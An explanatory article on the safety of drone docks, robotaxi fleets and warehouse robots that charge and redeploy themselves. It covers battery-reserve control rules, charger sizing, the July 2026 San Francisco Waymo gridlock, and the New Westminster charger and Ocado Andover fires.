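# Drone swarms and autonomous fleets that charge, repair and redeploy themselves: safety assurance and human override

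## What a self-maintaining fleet is

A self-maintaining fleet is a group of uncrewed vehicles that do a job, return, recharge or refuel, check themselves and go out again with few people involved. The vehicles can be aircraft, cars, ships or warehouse robots. No fleet in commercial service seems to complete this whole cycle without people. Software does most of the flying, driving and scheduling, but people still plug in chargers, wipe lenses, change propellers and retrieve broken-down vehicles. Operators want fewer of these workers because labour is expensive, and because a machine that needs nobody on site can stand ready overnight or on a platform far out at sea. Removing them creates a safety problem because they also notice when something is wrong.

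### One turn of the cycle

The easiest example to follow is the docked inspection drone, which is kept in a weatherproof box on a roof or next to a substation. It takes off from the box and lands back in it. The industry calls this "drone in a box", and the Chinese manufacturer DJI sells several versions.

A pilot used to drive to the site, unpack and inspect the aircraft, check the weather and decide whether to fly. Now somebody in an office schedules the flight in software, or an emergency call triggers it, and gauges on the dock measure wind and rain. DJI's *FAQ* lists the Dock 3's limits as 12 metres per second of wind and 2 millimetres of rain an hour. During the flight, the autopilot follows a stored route and steers around obstacles, whereas the pilot used to steer and keep the aircraft in sight. A person may or may not be watching the video.

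Software now tracks a drone's battery charge and turns the drone back for home, a decision that used to depend on the pilot's sense of how much charge was left. To land the drone, the software combines satellite positioning, corrected to within centimetres, with visual markers on the pad and inside the dock's lid.

The next task is supplying energy, which used to require a person to replace the flat battery. Dock 3 instead charges the battery inside the aircraft, which takes 27 minutes from 15% to 95% in mild weather. For Dock 4, DJI (2026) announced a mechanism that swaps the battery in 25 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *DJI’s first battery-swapping dock gets drones recharged and back in the air* reports that the company promises a new take-off within 45 seconds of landing. The long charge was a nuisance for operators, but it gave somebody time to look at the aircraft through the dock's camera,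 and 45 seconds is hardly enough for that.

Software has taken over less of the self-check than of any other task. DJI's *Dock 2 Elevates Automatic Drone Camera* (2024), the maintenance manual for an older model, describes a battery that evaluates its own condition and a dock that blocks further flights once the battery reaches the end of its life. A person with basic tools must visit to do nearly everything else in the manual. The visitor turns each motor by hand and listens for odd sounds, looks for nicks in the propellers and cracks in the arms, checks that the landing markers have not worn away, and clears out ant and rat nests. DJI recommends calibrating the aircraft every six months and doing maintenance every three months where the air is dusty or salty. Between visits, the aircraft relies on its sensors to detect faults.

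Repair follows the same pattern. Software counts hours and charge cycles and raises a warning, and a person does the work. DJI tells owners to send an aircraft with a jammed or noisy motor back to the factory. It rates the Dock 2 batteries for 400 cycles, so an aircraft that flew ten times a day, at about one cycle a flight, would need someone to bring it a new battery after about 40 days.

The last step is redeployment, which means sending a vehicle back to work after charging, checking or repair, or sending another in its place. Supervisors used to ask the mechanic whether the vehicle was fit to go. Dispatch software typically checks whether the battery is full and whether any fault report is open, so it may send out a vehicle with an unreported fault.

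### Fleets, swarms and the person's place

In this field, a fleet is a group of uncrewed vehicles that one operator runs, usually through central dispatch software. Waymo's software, for example, assigns each of its robotaxis its next trip. A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate mainly by local rules and messages among themselves, such as drones that hold formation by each keeping its distance from a leader. Many real systems mix the two. The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. A central dispatcher can recall every vehicle with one command, but it can also send them all the same bad instruction. A swarm may have no single place from which to do either.

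Such a system has a human *in* the loop if it waits for a person's approval before it acts, and a human *on* the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations* (Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues, 2024) describes a human-in-the-loop test of a drone built at the University of Southern Denmark. The drone could land on a power line and charge there by itself, but only after someone at a laptop clicked a button.

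A pending US rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight comes close to the on-the-loop arrangement. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the current rule requires a pilot or a chain of observers to keep each drone in view unless the regulator grants a waiver. Under the proposal, "flight coordinators" would monitor flights instead, and the operating company would be responsible for training them.

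### Four terms from safety engineering

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A drone flying over a motorway without enough charge to get home is a hazard, even if it lands without hurting anyone.

A safe state is a condition that a vehicle can enter after a fault and that leaves an acceptable level of risk. For a warehouse robot, this is nearly always standing still. For a drone in the air, stopping the motors is about the worst option, and the safe state is more likely a landing on a clear patch of ground that the operator chose beforehand. Cars fall somewhere between, because a robotaxi that stops can no longer hit someone at speed but may be blocking a fire engine. San Francisco firefighters filed dozens of reports in 2023 of driverless cars interfering with their work, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*.

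A latent fault is one that is present but has not yet shown itself or been detected. DJI's manual asks owners to clear debris from the alternate landing site, where the aircraft lands if it cannot use the dock. A pallet left on that site would be a latent fault, because every flight made while it was there would lack its safe state, and the flight records might not show it.

A common-cause failure is a single cause that disables several parts or vehicles at once. According to DJI's specifications, a power cut at the dock stops aircraft charging, air conditioning, and the heating of the lid and wind gauge, while a backup battery keeps the remaining functions running for more than four hours. In freezing weather, an operator could then face a stuck lid and an iced-up wind gauge while the aircraft is on its way back. If ten docks shared the same supply, all ten would lose these functions, and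 the nearest spare aircraft would be no help because it would be in one of those docks.

### How far autonomy reaches in 2026

Docked drones are probably the most developed self-maintaining fleets, at least outdoors. Police forces and industrial firms buy them as finished products. A sheriff's office in North Carolina has installed three docks that their maker says cover up to 200 square miles (DroneXL, *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network*, 2026). Docks at harder sites are still being demonstrated. Pallanich (2026), in *Shell Advances Drone Operations in the US Gulf*, describes one on Shell's floating Mars oil platform, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the company permission to approve its own flights beyond visual range.

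Delivery drones have a longer record of routine service. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone operators with a Part 135 certificate, the kind that small charter airlines hold. The drones fly automatically. At some companies they also land on charging pads by themselves, while at others staff have to change the battery and put the drone back on its launcher. Shop workers generally still load the parcel.

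Robotaxis show the widest gap between how much of the work is automated and how much of the upkeep is. They routinely drive with no one at the wheel, but their depots are full of people. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported in May that Waymo's newest model, a minivan called the Ojai, went into public service in California and Arizona with no human supervision. At a San Francisco depot in 2024, Understanding AI's reporter learned that cars had begun driving themselves to an available charger, so Waymo no longer had to pay drivers to move them around the lot. A technician still had to plug in each car when a low-battery icon lit up on its roof.

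Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that about 70 workers at each depot of a fleet of more than 3,800 cars handle parking, charging, data collection, repairs and cleaning up after passengers. The staffing figure is rough because the details come from an interview that one contractor gave to another outlet. Tesla also relies on staff. Its trip-planning software sends robotaxis to public chargers, where operators plug them in by hand, according to Popa's *Tesla is building Superchargers only its robotaxis can use* (2026). In late October staff were still doing this and also moving cars that had parked too far from the charger, according to IT之家's *特斯拉拟用Optimus为Robotaxi充电，终极目标无线充电* (2026). Tesla plans to have its humanoid robot Optimus plug in the cars temporarily, and later to replace the plug with wireless charging.

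Other companies have got a little further with plugging in. In *机器人能给车自动充电了*, 林 (2026) describes watching a driverless car pull into a bay at a public charging site in Beijing, where a soft robotic arm opened the charging flap, inserted the connector and started the charge. The operator says the site can serve more than 130 car models. The reporter's single visit, around the maker's own launch event, shows that the arm works but not how often it misses. *MINIEYE, StarCharge partner on automated charging hubs for driverless fleets* (Monika, 2026) reports a plan by two Chinese firms for charging sites with little or no staff.

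Warehouse robots have charged themselves for years, which is easier for them because they run on flat indoor floors, often behind fences, and can drive onto charging contacts between jobs. People still go in to pick up dropped goods, free stuck robots and carry out repairs. By contrast, small uncrewed survey vessels powered by wind and sun can stay at sea for months, but they return to a port where people scrape the hull and replace worn parts. A ship meant to go without a mechanic for long stretches, such as the American prototype *Defiant*, is still an experiment.

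People also still recover disabled or stranded vehicles nearly everywhere. A robotaxi whose computer has failed needs a tow truck, and someone has to collect in person a drone that has landed at its alternate site.

### Drones4Safety

The European project Drones4Safety tried to remove people from more of the cycle than most projects do. It began in 2020 with nine partners and a budget of 3.5 million euros, partly in response to the 2018 bridge collapse in Genoa (Wittrock, 2023, *Self-flying Inspection Drones Can Save Lives and Billions of Euros*). The partners wanted drones that would inspect bridges and railways in groups and never have to return to a base, because they could charge from power and rail lines along the way.

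*DRONES4SAFETY*, from CINEA, the EU agency for climate and infrastructure projects, describes how this was meant to work. When the battery runs low, cloud software and satellite positioning guide the drone towards the nearest overhead line, and its sensors find the cable. On an alternating-current line, the drone draws energy from the cable's magnetic field. On a direct-current railway line, a converter lowers the line's voltage to the drone's. The drones divide the inspection among themselves, and a cloud server searches their pictures for defects.

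There is good evidence that drones can recharge themselves. The team first recharged a drone from a high-voltage line in 2022. A later test by Hoang and colleagues, from the project leader's group, ran for more than two hours at an outdoor line in Odense. The drone completed five rounds of flying, landing on the cable, charging and taking off. Without human help, it broke off one landing because it had strayed outside its safety margins, then tried again.

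That test also had important limits. The "inspection" consisted of hovering under the cable, and the drone used only about a fifth of its battery in each round. Because a person clicked to start and stop each charge, the researchers could not test the automatic rule for when to break off work and go to charge, which is arguably the decision safety depends on most. The claim of essentially unlimited endurance also has to be weighed against the charging time. The drone can fly for 7.5 minutes, and it cannot reliably lift off with less than 45% of its charge. The test line supplied about 50 watts. Based on the charging times that Hoang and colleagues give, refilling the usable part of the battery at that rate would take around an hour and three quarters, so the drone would spend over nine tenths of its time charging.

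The drones would also depend on the power line. The gripper holds on magnetically, and when the current in the line is too weak, the drone uses its own battery to keep its grip. An outage would be a common-cause failure, because it would stop every drone on that line from charging and start draining their batteries.

There is less evidence for the swarm half. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report, describes swarm functions that the partners developed and partly tested in simulation, and a deliberately simple formation scheme in which drones follow a leader. It also notes that regulation did not yet cover autonomous flights or swarms. In late 2023 the project leader expected commercial self-charging drones in three or four years, and the team thought whole swarms might follow by 2028.

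The first forecast may turn out about right. Switchgear Magazine's *Self-Charging Drones Offer Utilities Continuous Line Maintenance* describes a start-up, Nomadic Drones, whose two-kilogram aircraft, according to the company, perch on power lines and recharge in around two hours. A Czech university team, CTU FEE, has demonstrated cooperating drones on five or six kilometres of power line.

A pilot in the Odense test would have handled the aircraft several times an hour, because each battery gave 7.5 minutes of flight. He would probably have felt a loose arm or seen a chipped propeller without deliberately inspecting the aircraft. Few procedures would list this as a check, so an engineer who automates the charging can remove it without knowing it existed. This raises the question of which safety checks disappear when people leave the cycle, and what replaces them.

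## Returning to charge in time

Software replaces the pilot's judgment of when to head home with a rule that a vehicle must always hold enough charge to reach a charger, plus a margin. Engineers can build a controller that provably obeys this rule, as long as the figures it uses are right. In practice, batteries age, wind and traffic change how much energy the trip takes, and other vehicles may be using the chargers.

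### The reserve rule as a barrier function

Suppose a drone is at position $x$ with energy $E$ in its battery. It needs $E_{\text{return}}(x)$ to fly from there to the charger, and its operator wants it to land with at least $E_{\min}$ left. The energy it can still spend on work is

$$h = E - E_{\text{return}}(x) - E_{\min}$$

and the rule is that $h$ must never fall below zero. Control engineers call $h$ a barrier function. It is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the edge.

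For example, a drone that flies at 10 metres per second and drains a full battery in 30 minutes uses 3.3% of the battery a minute. From three kilometres away, the flight home takes five minutes and 16.7% of the battery. With a margin of 20%, the drone has to turn back when it is down to 36.7%.

The simplest controller would check $h$ every so often and order a return when it reached zero. By then the drone might be flying away from the charger at full speed, and it would overshoot the limit before it had turned round. A barrier controller acts earlier, because it limits how fast $h$ may fall:

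$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer picks. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as $h$ does and is zero when $h$ reaches zero. In the worst case, $h$ decays exponentially toward zero without crossing it.

The drone's motion determines how fast $h$ falls. This example assumes for simplicity that the drone draws the same power whatever it does. If it flies straight away from the charger, the battery loses 3.3 points of charge a minute and the charge needed to get home rises by 3.3 points a minute, so $h$ falls by 6.7 points a minute. If it circles the charger at a constant distance, $h$ falls by 3.3 points a minute. If it flies straight home, $h$ stays constant, because the charge needed for the remaining journey falls as fast as the battery drains. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5 per minute, the drone may fly outwards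 at full speed until $h$ is down to 13.3 points, and may circle until it is down to 6.7. When $h$ reaches zero, the drone can only fly straight home.

Many times a second, the controller takes the velocity that the mission software proposes and sends the motors the closest velocity that satisfies the inequality. For most of a flight, the proposed velocity already satisfies it, so the controller passes it on unchanged. The mission software needs no information about the battery, so engineers can use the same controller for almost any task.

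### Tests on real robots

*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) uses barrier functions to keep a team of robots working for much longer than one battery charge lasts. The barrier is $h = (E_{\text{chg}} - E)(E - E_{\min})$, which is positive while the charge, $E$, lies between the minimum, $E_{\min}$, and a full level, $E_{\text{chg}}$. The controller uses a map of how strongly a robot would charge at each place to steer a robot with a low battery towards places where its charge would rise. The barrier has no term for the journey back to charge.

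A robot's velocity changes its position, position changes the charging rate, and only the charging rate changes the energy, so velocity does not appear in $dh/dt$. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore define a second function, $h_2 = dh/dt + \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is another positive constant, and keep that above zero as well. The rate of change of $h_2$ does depend on velocity, so the controller can influence it by adjusting the robot's velocity.

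The battery model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the motors always run at full power, so a real battery drains more slowly than the model predicts. A softer rule keeps a robot on the charger until its battery is full. Without that rule, the robot in a one-robot simulation visited the chargers more often and strayed further from its task.

In the physical test, seven small wheeled robots spread out to monitor an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one edge. Every robot's measured charge stayed between the two limits, but the group covered the area less well whenever some robots were charging.

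The test shows that the method works on real batteries, but no robot was more than a few metres from a charger. The equations suggest that the method could fail at a larger site, because the term that steers a robot is proportional to the slope of the charging map, and the map may be flat a kilometre from the nearest charger. The controller would then have no direction to steer in. A barrier with an explicit $E_{\text{return}}$ avoids this, but someone has to estimate the energy needed for the return journey.

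*Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control via PDE-Constrained Optimization for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2026) sets the same kind of hard limit for a team that must spread over an area in a chosen pattern. In the experiment, four wheeled robots moved around a four-metre square, starting with charges of 29%, 89%, 24% and 39%. The robot with 24% went to the charging zone first. All four stayed above the minimum charge, even though two robots got in the way of another. The researchers simulated the batteries to shorten the experiment, so the test could not reveal a battery that held less than its gauge showed.

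### Taking turns at the charger

A drone can obey the reserve rule and still find another drone on the charger when it arrives. Naveed, Panagou and colleagues address this in *meSch* (2024), a scheduling method for robots that share one charging station. The station may move, for instance on a ground vehicle, so its exact position is uncertain.

At fixed intervals, the scheduler calculates where each robot would meet the charging station and how much energy it should have left on arrival in case the station is not quite where expected. It then plans a candidate path that continues the robot's task a little longer before going to the meeting point. The robot adopts this path only if it leaves enough energy and there is enough of a gap between this robot's return and the others'. Otherwise, the robot keeps the last path that met both conditions, which already ends at the station.

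Panagou's group calls this pattern gatekeeper. It is related to the runtime monitor, a simple program that watches a complex controller and can take control from it. Its advantage over a barrier function alone is that the robot always has a complete, checked plan for reaching the charger.

The method's weak point is the central computer that spaces out the robots' returns. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) presents a later version that also gives the robots a fail-safe return schedule, based on their current charge, to use if that computer fails.

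### How many chargers a fleet needs

No schedule can help if there are too few chargers. In a steady cycle each vehicle spends $T_{\text{charge}}$ out of every $T_{\text{work}} + T_{\text{charge}}$ minutes on a charger, so a fleet of $N$ vehicles needs

$$N \times \frac{T_{\text{charge}}}{T_{\text{work}} + T_{\text{charge}}}$$

chargers. Forty drones that fly for 30 minutes and charge for 45 need 40 × 45/75, which is 24. If a headwind cuts the flight to 20 minutes, they need 40 × 45/65, or 28 after rounding up.

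An operator with only 24 chargers would then have a queue. The chargers can charge 24 drones every 45 minutes, so charging all 40 takes 75 minutes. Each drone spends 65 of those minutes flying and charging, so it waits ten minutes on average. If the 20-minute flight uses 80% of the battery, the remaining 20% would last about five minutes in the same wind. The drones therefore cannot wait in the air, and the site needs space for five or six of them to wait on the ground. The queue also forms when the wind is strong enough that every journey home takes more energy.

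Even in calm weather, 24 chargers is a bare minimum, because the formula gives an average. If the drones come and go independently, more than 24 will need a charger about 44% of the time. Thirty chargers would be enough about 98% of the time. These percentages don't apply after a storm warning, which brings the whole fleet home together. With 24 chargers, 16 drones would then have to wait 45 minutes to start charging.

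Old batteries lengthen the queue too. Saxena, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Energy Awareness and Robustness for Intelligent Drones*, put the same amount of energy into a nearly new drone battery and one that had been through more than 130 cycles. The new one took 79 minutes and the old one took 113. The two charged identically for the first 34 minutes. The old battery then reached the voltage at which the charger has to start reducing the current, while the new one charged at full current until about the 45th minute.

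If ageing lengthened a 45-minute charge in the same proportion, it would take 64 minutes. The table shows the effect on the fleet of 40. The two rows for aged batteries understate the effect of ageing because they leave out the flight time that old batteries also lose.

| Conditions | Flight (minutes) | Charge (minutes) | Chargers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, new batteries | 30 | 45 | 24 |
| Headwind, new batteries | 20 | 45 | 28 |
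| Calm, aged batteries | 30 | 64 | 28 |
| Headwind, aged batteries | 20 | 64 | 31 |

An operator could shorten the charge by raising the current. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a starting current of 6.4 amperes fully charged a battery in 72 minutes, compared with 207 minutes at 1.8 amperes. But higher currents age the battery faster, which lengthens later charges, and heat at the charger creates a fire risk.

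Another option is to send drones out before they are fully charged, since the last part of a charge is the slowest. Saxena and colleagues suggest this to free chargers for other drones. Notomista and Egerstedt's rule instead keeps a robot on the charger until it is fully charged, but their simulated robot had no competition for a charger. Where drones are queuing, partial charging is probably better, though each drone then flies shorter trips and lands more often.

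*Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) uses a planning model in which each robot switches between working, returning and recharging, and the charging rate falls as the battery fills. Planning with a constant rate would mean that chargers come free later than planned.

### What breaks the guarantee

The proof behind a barrier function applies to the $h$ that the controller computes. If the battery holds less energy than the software estimates, or the journey home uses more, the true $h$ may already be negative while the computed one is well above zero.

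Software estimates the remaining energy from voltage and current because no sensor measures it directly. The estimate is usually a percentage of what the battery can hold, and that total shrinks with age. If the battery of the drone that turns back at 36.7% has lost a fifth of its capacity and the software still assumes the original figure, the drone will land with about 13% of a new battery's charge instead of 20%. This is a latent fault, because the margin absorbs the error on every normal flight and nobody notices.

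The energy needed for the return trip is also an estimate. Saxena and colleagues used data from more than 100 flights to build a model that predicts the energy used in different manoeuvres with an average error of 5.6%. On a return that needs 16.7% of the battery, that is an error of about one percentage point. The weather can cause a much larger error. A headwind of 4 metres per second would slow the example drone from 10 metres per second over the ground to 6, and the return would take 27.8% of the battery. If the controller had assumed still air, the drone would land with 8.9% of the battery left, or about 1.5% if the battery were also aged.

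The drone that Saxena and colleagues tested used less energy over a fixed distance at higher speeds, because the flight took less time and the power rose only a little. Flying more slowly would therefore not save charge. Climbing took about 30% more power than descending, so a return route over a hill or a building uses more energy than a level route of the same length.

A blocked route is harder to handle than a bad estimate. When a road closes or an authority bans flights over an area, $E_{\text{return}}$ jumps. The barrier controller can only prevent gradual falls in $h$, so $h$ may go from positive to negative before the controller can respond. A wide enough margin would cover the detour, but the operator would have to know in advance how long it might be.

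For a car in a traffic jam, even a detour may not exist. Its journey home has a cost per kilometre and also a cost per minute, because the computers, sensors and air conditioning draw power while it stands still:

$$E_{\text{return}} = c\,d + P_{\text{idle}}\,t$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $c$ the energy used per kilometre, $P_{\text{idle}}$ the power drawn at a standstill and $t$ the journey time. Suppose a robotaxi is 10 kilometres from its depot, uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre and draws 3 kilowatts at a standstill. Driving home takes 2 kilowatt-hours, and sitting in a three-hour jam takes another 9. A reserve based on distance alone would cover less than a fifth of the 11 kilowatt-hours needed. The controller cannot protect $h$ by steering, because the car is stuck in traffic.

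### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Some of Waymo's robotaxis ran out of charge in a traffic jam after the Independence Day fireworks in San Francisco, and crews had to tow them away. More than 100,000 people had gone to the northern edge of the city to watch a display at the Golden Gate Bridge, far more than the city had expected, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). The closure of the bridge added to the traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars were stuck after the display, mostly in and around the Presidio, a park with few roads out.

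Waymo declined to tell KQED how many cars had trouble, so there is no public count of flat batteries. The available numbers count stuck cars, each in only one place. A witness who filmed the jam estimated about 20 (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). A photograph published by KQED shows more than 30 cars that blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that another line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, a key connection inside the Presidio.

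Reports of how long the disruption lasted are just as incomplete. Witnesses saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, and Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026), which draws on other outlets and social media. KALW's *SF Supervisor demanding answers to city traffic gridlock after holiday fireworks show* (2026) reports that some spectators could not leave the Marina District until the early hours of Sunday.

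Waymo blamed the congestion and, in its fullest explanation, quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), also mentioned unplanned road closures near the fireworks. Some cars drove off by themselves once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery while idling. The company reported no injuries. Two cars also drove over lit fireworks that night, and one, which was unoccupied, caught fire.

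The explanation is plausible and matches the idling term in the reserve rule. But Waymo's statements don't include how much charge the cars had when they entered the area, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars went in with too little charge or whether an exceptional jam drained a sensible reserve.

Many people in the area reported losing phone service, which may have kept some cars idling for longer. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help from a remote assistant. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen of these assistants, too few for 100 cars stuck at once.

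The robotaxis were only one cause of the jam. The city's transport agency told KQED that its system could not handle so many people. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed the stalled cars in a letter to city supervisors. It reported that at 9 p.m. 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less, twice as bad by its measure as during an air show the previous October. Those figures don't establish what slowed the traffic. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things", according to Barmann. The jam and the flat batteries made each other worse. A car that ran flat blocked its lane, which kept the cars behind it idling for longer, and the tow trucks had to get through the same traffic.

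The fleet's operator could have prevented this, because the date and place of the fireworks were public. Dispatch software could have kept cars with a low charge out of the area and made sure every car it sent in had enough extra charge to idle for a few hours. It could also have directed cars to park off the road while they still had enough charge to move.

On 16 July the mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for statewide standards. The county transportation authority's *Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026) lists four requirements the letter proposes for companies before they operate at major events. Companies would have to prevent vehicles from remaining stranded in traffic lanes, adjust operations in real time, share operational information with local agencies, and prove their readiness in tests rather than in live service. None of the four sets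 a minimum charge, though the first would cover a car stranded in a lane by a flat battery.

Lurie summed up his approach as "prove it before you deploy it" (quoted in Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). The letter also cites reports that the manual overrides meant for police and firefighters had not worked as designed that night (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The letter presents the jam as a second warning, after a power cut in December 2025 immobilised Waymo cars across the city.

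Mayor Daniel Lurie can do little more than ask, because two state bodies regulate robotaxis, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) explains. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked city departments to account for the gridlock, and fellow supervisor Stephen Sherrill called for a hearing to help the city manage traffic better at its Fleet Week events in October. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill that would give officials a 24-hour hotline to robotaxi companies and a way to close areas to driverless cars in an emergency. Lurie supports the bill, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

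On 14 August, six weeks after the fireworks, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. The decision, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), records that staff asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions and received them that month. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff ruled that this was outside their review, because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on the road.

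## Faults at the charger and the fuel line

A bad connection between a vehicle and its energy supply can start a fire. Chargers pass large currents through metal contacts that wear slightly with each connection, and a dock whose drone flies ten times a day makes 3,650 connections a year. Operators also tend to park charging vehicles close together because floor space is expensive, so one burning vehicle can ignite others. In a fleet that runs with few people, there may be nobody nearby to smell hot plastic.

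### Poor contacts and damaged cells

Every electrical contact has some resistance, and a current flowing through it produces heat:

$$P = I^2 R$$

Here $P$ is the heat in watts, $I$ the current in amperes and $R$ the resistance in ohms. Suppose a warehouse robot charges at 50 amperes and 48 volts. A clean contact with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm gives off a harmless 2.5 watts. If dirt and wear raise the resistance to 20 thousandths of an ohm, the contact gives off 50 watts, about as much as a soldering iron. The charger may not detect the fault, because the voltage drop across the contact is only one volt out of 48.

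A poor contact heats up much more during fast charging because the heat rises with the square of the current. Saxena and colleagues shortened a drone's charging time by starting at 6.4 amperes instead of 1.8, which would produce nearly 13 times as much heat in the same contact.

A robot that parks slightly out of line has a similar problem, because its contacts touch over a smaller area. If the robot moves while current flows, the contacts separate and the current can jump the gap as an arc, which is hot enough to ignite plastic. A charger can guard against this by checking the connection before it supplies current and switching off before the robot leaves.

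Small conveniences can weaken charging precautions. ARIA, the French government's record of industrial accidents, describes a forklift charging fire that the operator blamed largely on the cables. Adhesive tape stopped them from folding naturally, and nobody regularly checked their condition. The designers of the charging station had also left the cable guides off some batteries to make them easier to connect.

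The battery can be at fault too. If a charger keeps supplying current to a full cell, the materials inside start to break down. A cell damaged by a crash or by water may fail during a normal charge, or while idle. In 2018 a Kiwibot, a small delivery robot, caught fire while idling on the Berkeley campus. The BBC's *Kiwibot delivery robot catches fire after 'human error'* reports that the company had installed a defective battery by mistake. A passer-by put the fire out. The company then added software to monitor every battery, though this can only find damage that changes what the sensors measure.

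### Thermal runaway

A thin separator keeps the two electrodes in a lithium-ion cell apart. Damage, overcharging or outside heat can make it fail, and the electrodes then short-circuit. The resulting heat sets off chemical reactions that release flammable gas and more heat. Once the cell produces heat faster than it can lose it, which is called thermal runaway, switching off the charger no longer helps. The cell heats its neighbours until they go into thermal runaway too. A robotaxi's battery can burn at more than 1,000°C, according to Scientific American, and may reignite hours or days after firefighters put it out.

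A fire on 11 October 2025 in New Westminster, near Vancouver, shows how slowly the danger can build at an unattended charger. The charger had its own 160-kilowatt-hour battery so that it could charge cars faster than the local grid allowed. In *Incident Summary #II-1977850-2025*, the regulator Technical Safety BC found that a technician in California had connected to the charger remotely to test its cooling. He put it into a diagnostic mode that bypassed the automatic temperature controls, accidentally turned on the battery heater, and left both the mode and the heater on.

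The battery was then at about 35°C. Just over seven hours later it reached 55°C, and the charger alerted the maintenance company by silent email. Nobody noticed the email, and the system did not alert anyone else, including the filling station's staff. More than 18 hours later, at 82°C, the battery went into thermal runaway. The fire destroyed the charger and damaged a car at the next one, and the fire department evacuated a restaurant.

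The temperature log documents this case unusually well. The sensor worked and there was plenty of time to act, but the technician had disabled the only automatic response. The maintenance company has since limited how long a charger can stay in diagnostic mode and how long its heater can run in that mode, and it has changed how staff handle alerts. A fleet operator whose technicians look after hundreds of chargers remotely would need the same limits.

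### Andover, 5 February 2019

People also disabled an automatic protection in the best-known fire at a robot warehouse, which belonged to the British online grocer Ocado and stood in Andover, Hampshire. Its robots drove along the top of two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and lifted out containers of groceries. The grids had no aisles and were not meant for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) puts the number of robots at more than 500, but its follow-up report two months later puts it at more than 1,000.

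At 01:41 an electrical arc formed while a robot was charging. A fault in a charging unit at the edge of a grid ignited the robot's plastic lid, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The building's smoke detection system, which sampled the air, did not detect the fire. An engineer saw the flames at 02:15, 34 minutes after the arc formed.

Staff at first tried to put the fire out themselves and did not call the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26. Staff turned them off for five minutes, saw that the fire was still burning and turned them back on. They then called for help, about an hour after the fire began. Security-camera footage of the fire starting and spreading supports this timeline.

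By then the fire was deep inside a grid that firefighters could not enter. They tried hoses, foam and a high-pressure water lance without success, and the building burned for four days. More than 300 firefighters were there at the height of the fire. About 100 residents had to leave their homes because a cylinder holding three tonnes of ammonia might explode. Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire* reports that nobody was seriously hurt but the building was a total loss, which Ocado said cost it £110 million.

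The fire service blamed the failed detection, the late call and the interruption to the sprinklers. Accounts differ on how much the five minutes mattered. The service found that the fire grew significantly in that time, and BAFSA, a sprinkler trade body, argues that the sprinklers could otherwise have kept it small for many hours. But the Business Sprinkler Alliance, another industry group, understood that sprinklers and firefighters had contained the fire at first and that it escalated late on Wednesday afternoon, more than a day later. IFSEC Global, which quotes this account, notes that it conflicts with the fire service's. If the Alliance is right, the five minutes cannot fully explain why the fire escalated.

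The fire service was also defending its own position. It used the first report to reaffirm its policy of promoting sprinklers, and Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019) concludes that its crews could not have saved the building. Neither report estimates what would have happened if the sprinklers had stayed on.

Ocado's changes mostly dealt with how the fire started and why nobody noticed it. The company removed the plastic lids, which had no practical purpose. It also added smoke detectors near likely sources of fire and planned heat sensors for the grids without them. It said no other site used the same first-generation charging units. Later it introduced metal containers to slow the spread of fire, according to Robotics 24/7's *Warehouse automation companies address fire-risk concerns* (2025).

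The failed smoke detection was a latent fault, and a realistic test might have found it. A fire specialist writing for IFSEC Global describes lighting small test fires where air currents make detection hardest, and finding that surprisingly many systems miss them. Other protections may depend on the same detectors. Ocado disputes a press report and says a safety system stopped the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off. That system would have done nothing during the half hour when the detectors missed the fire.

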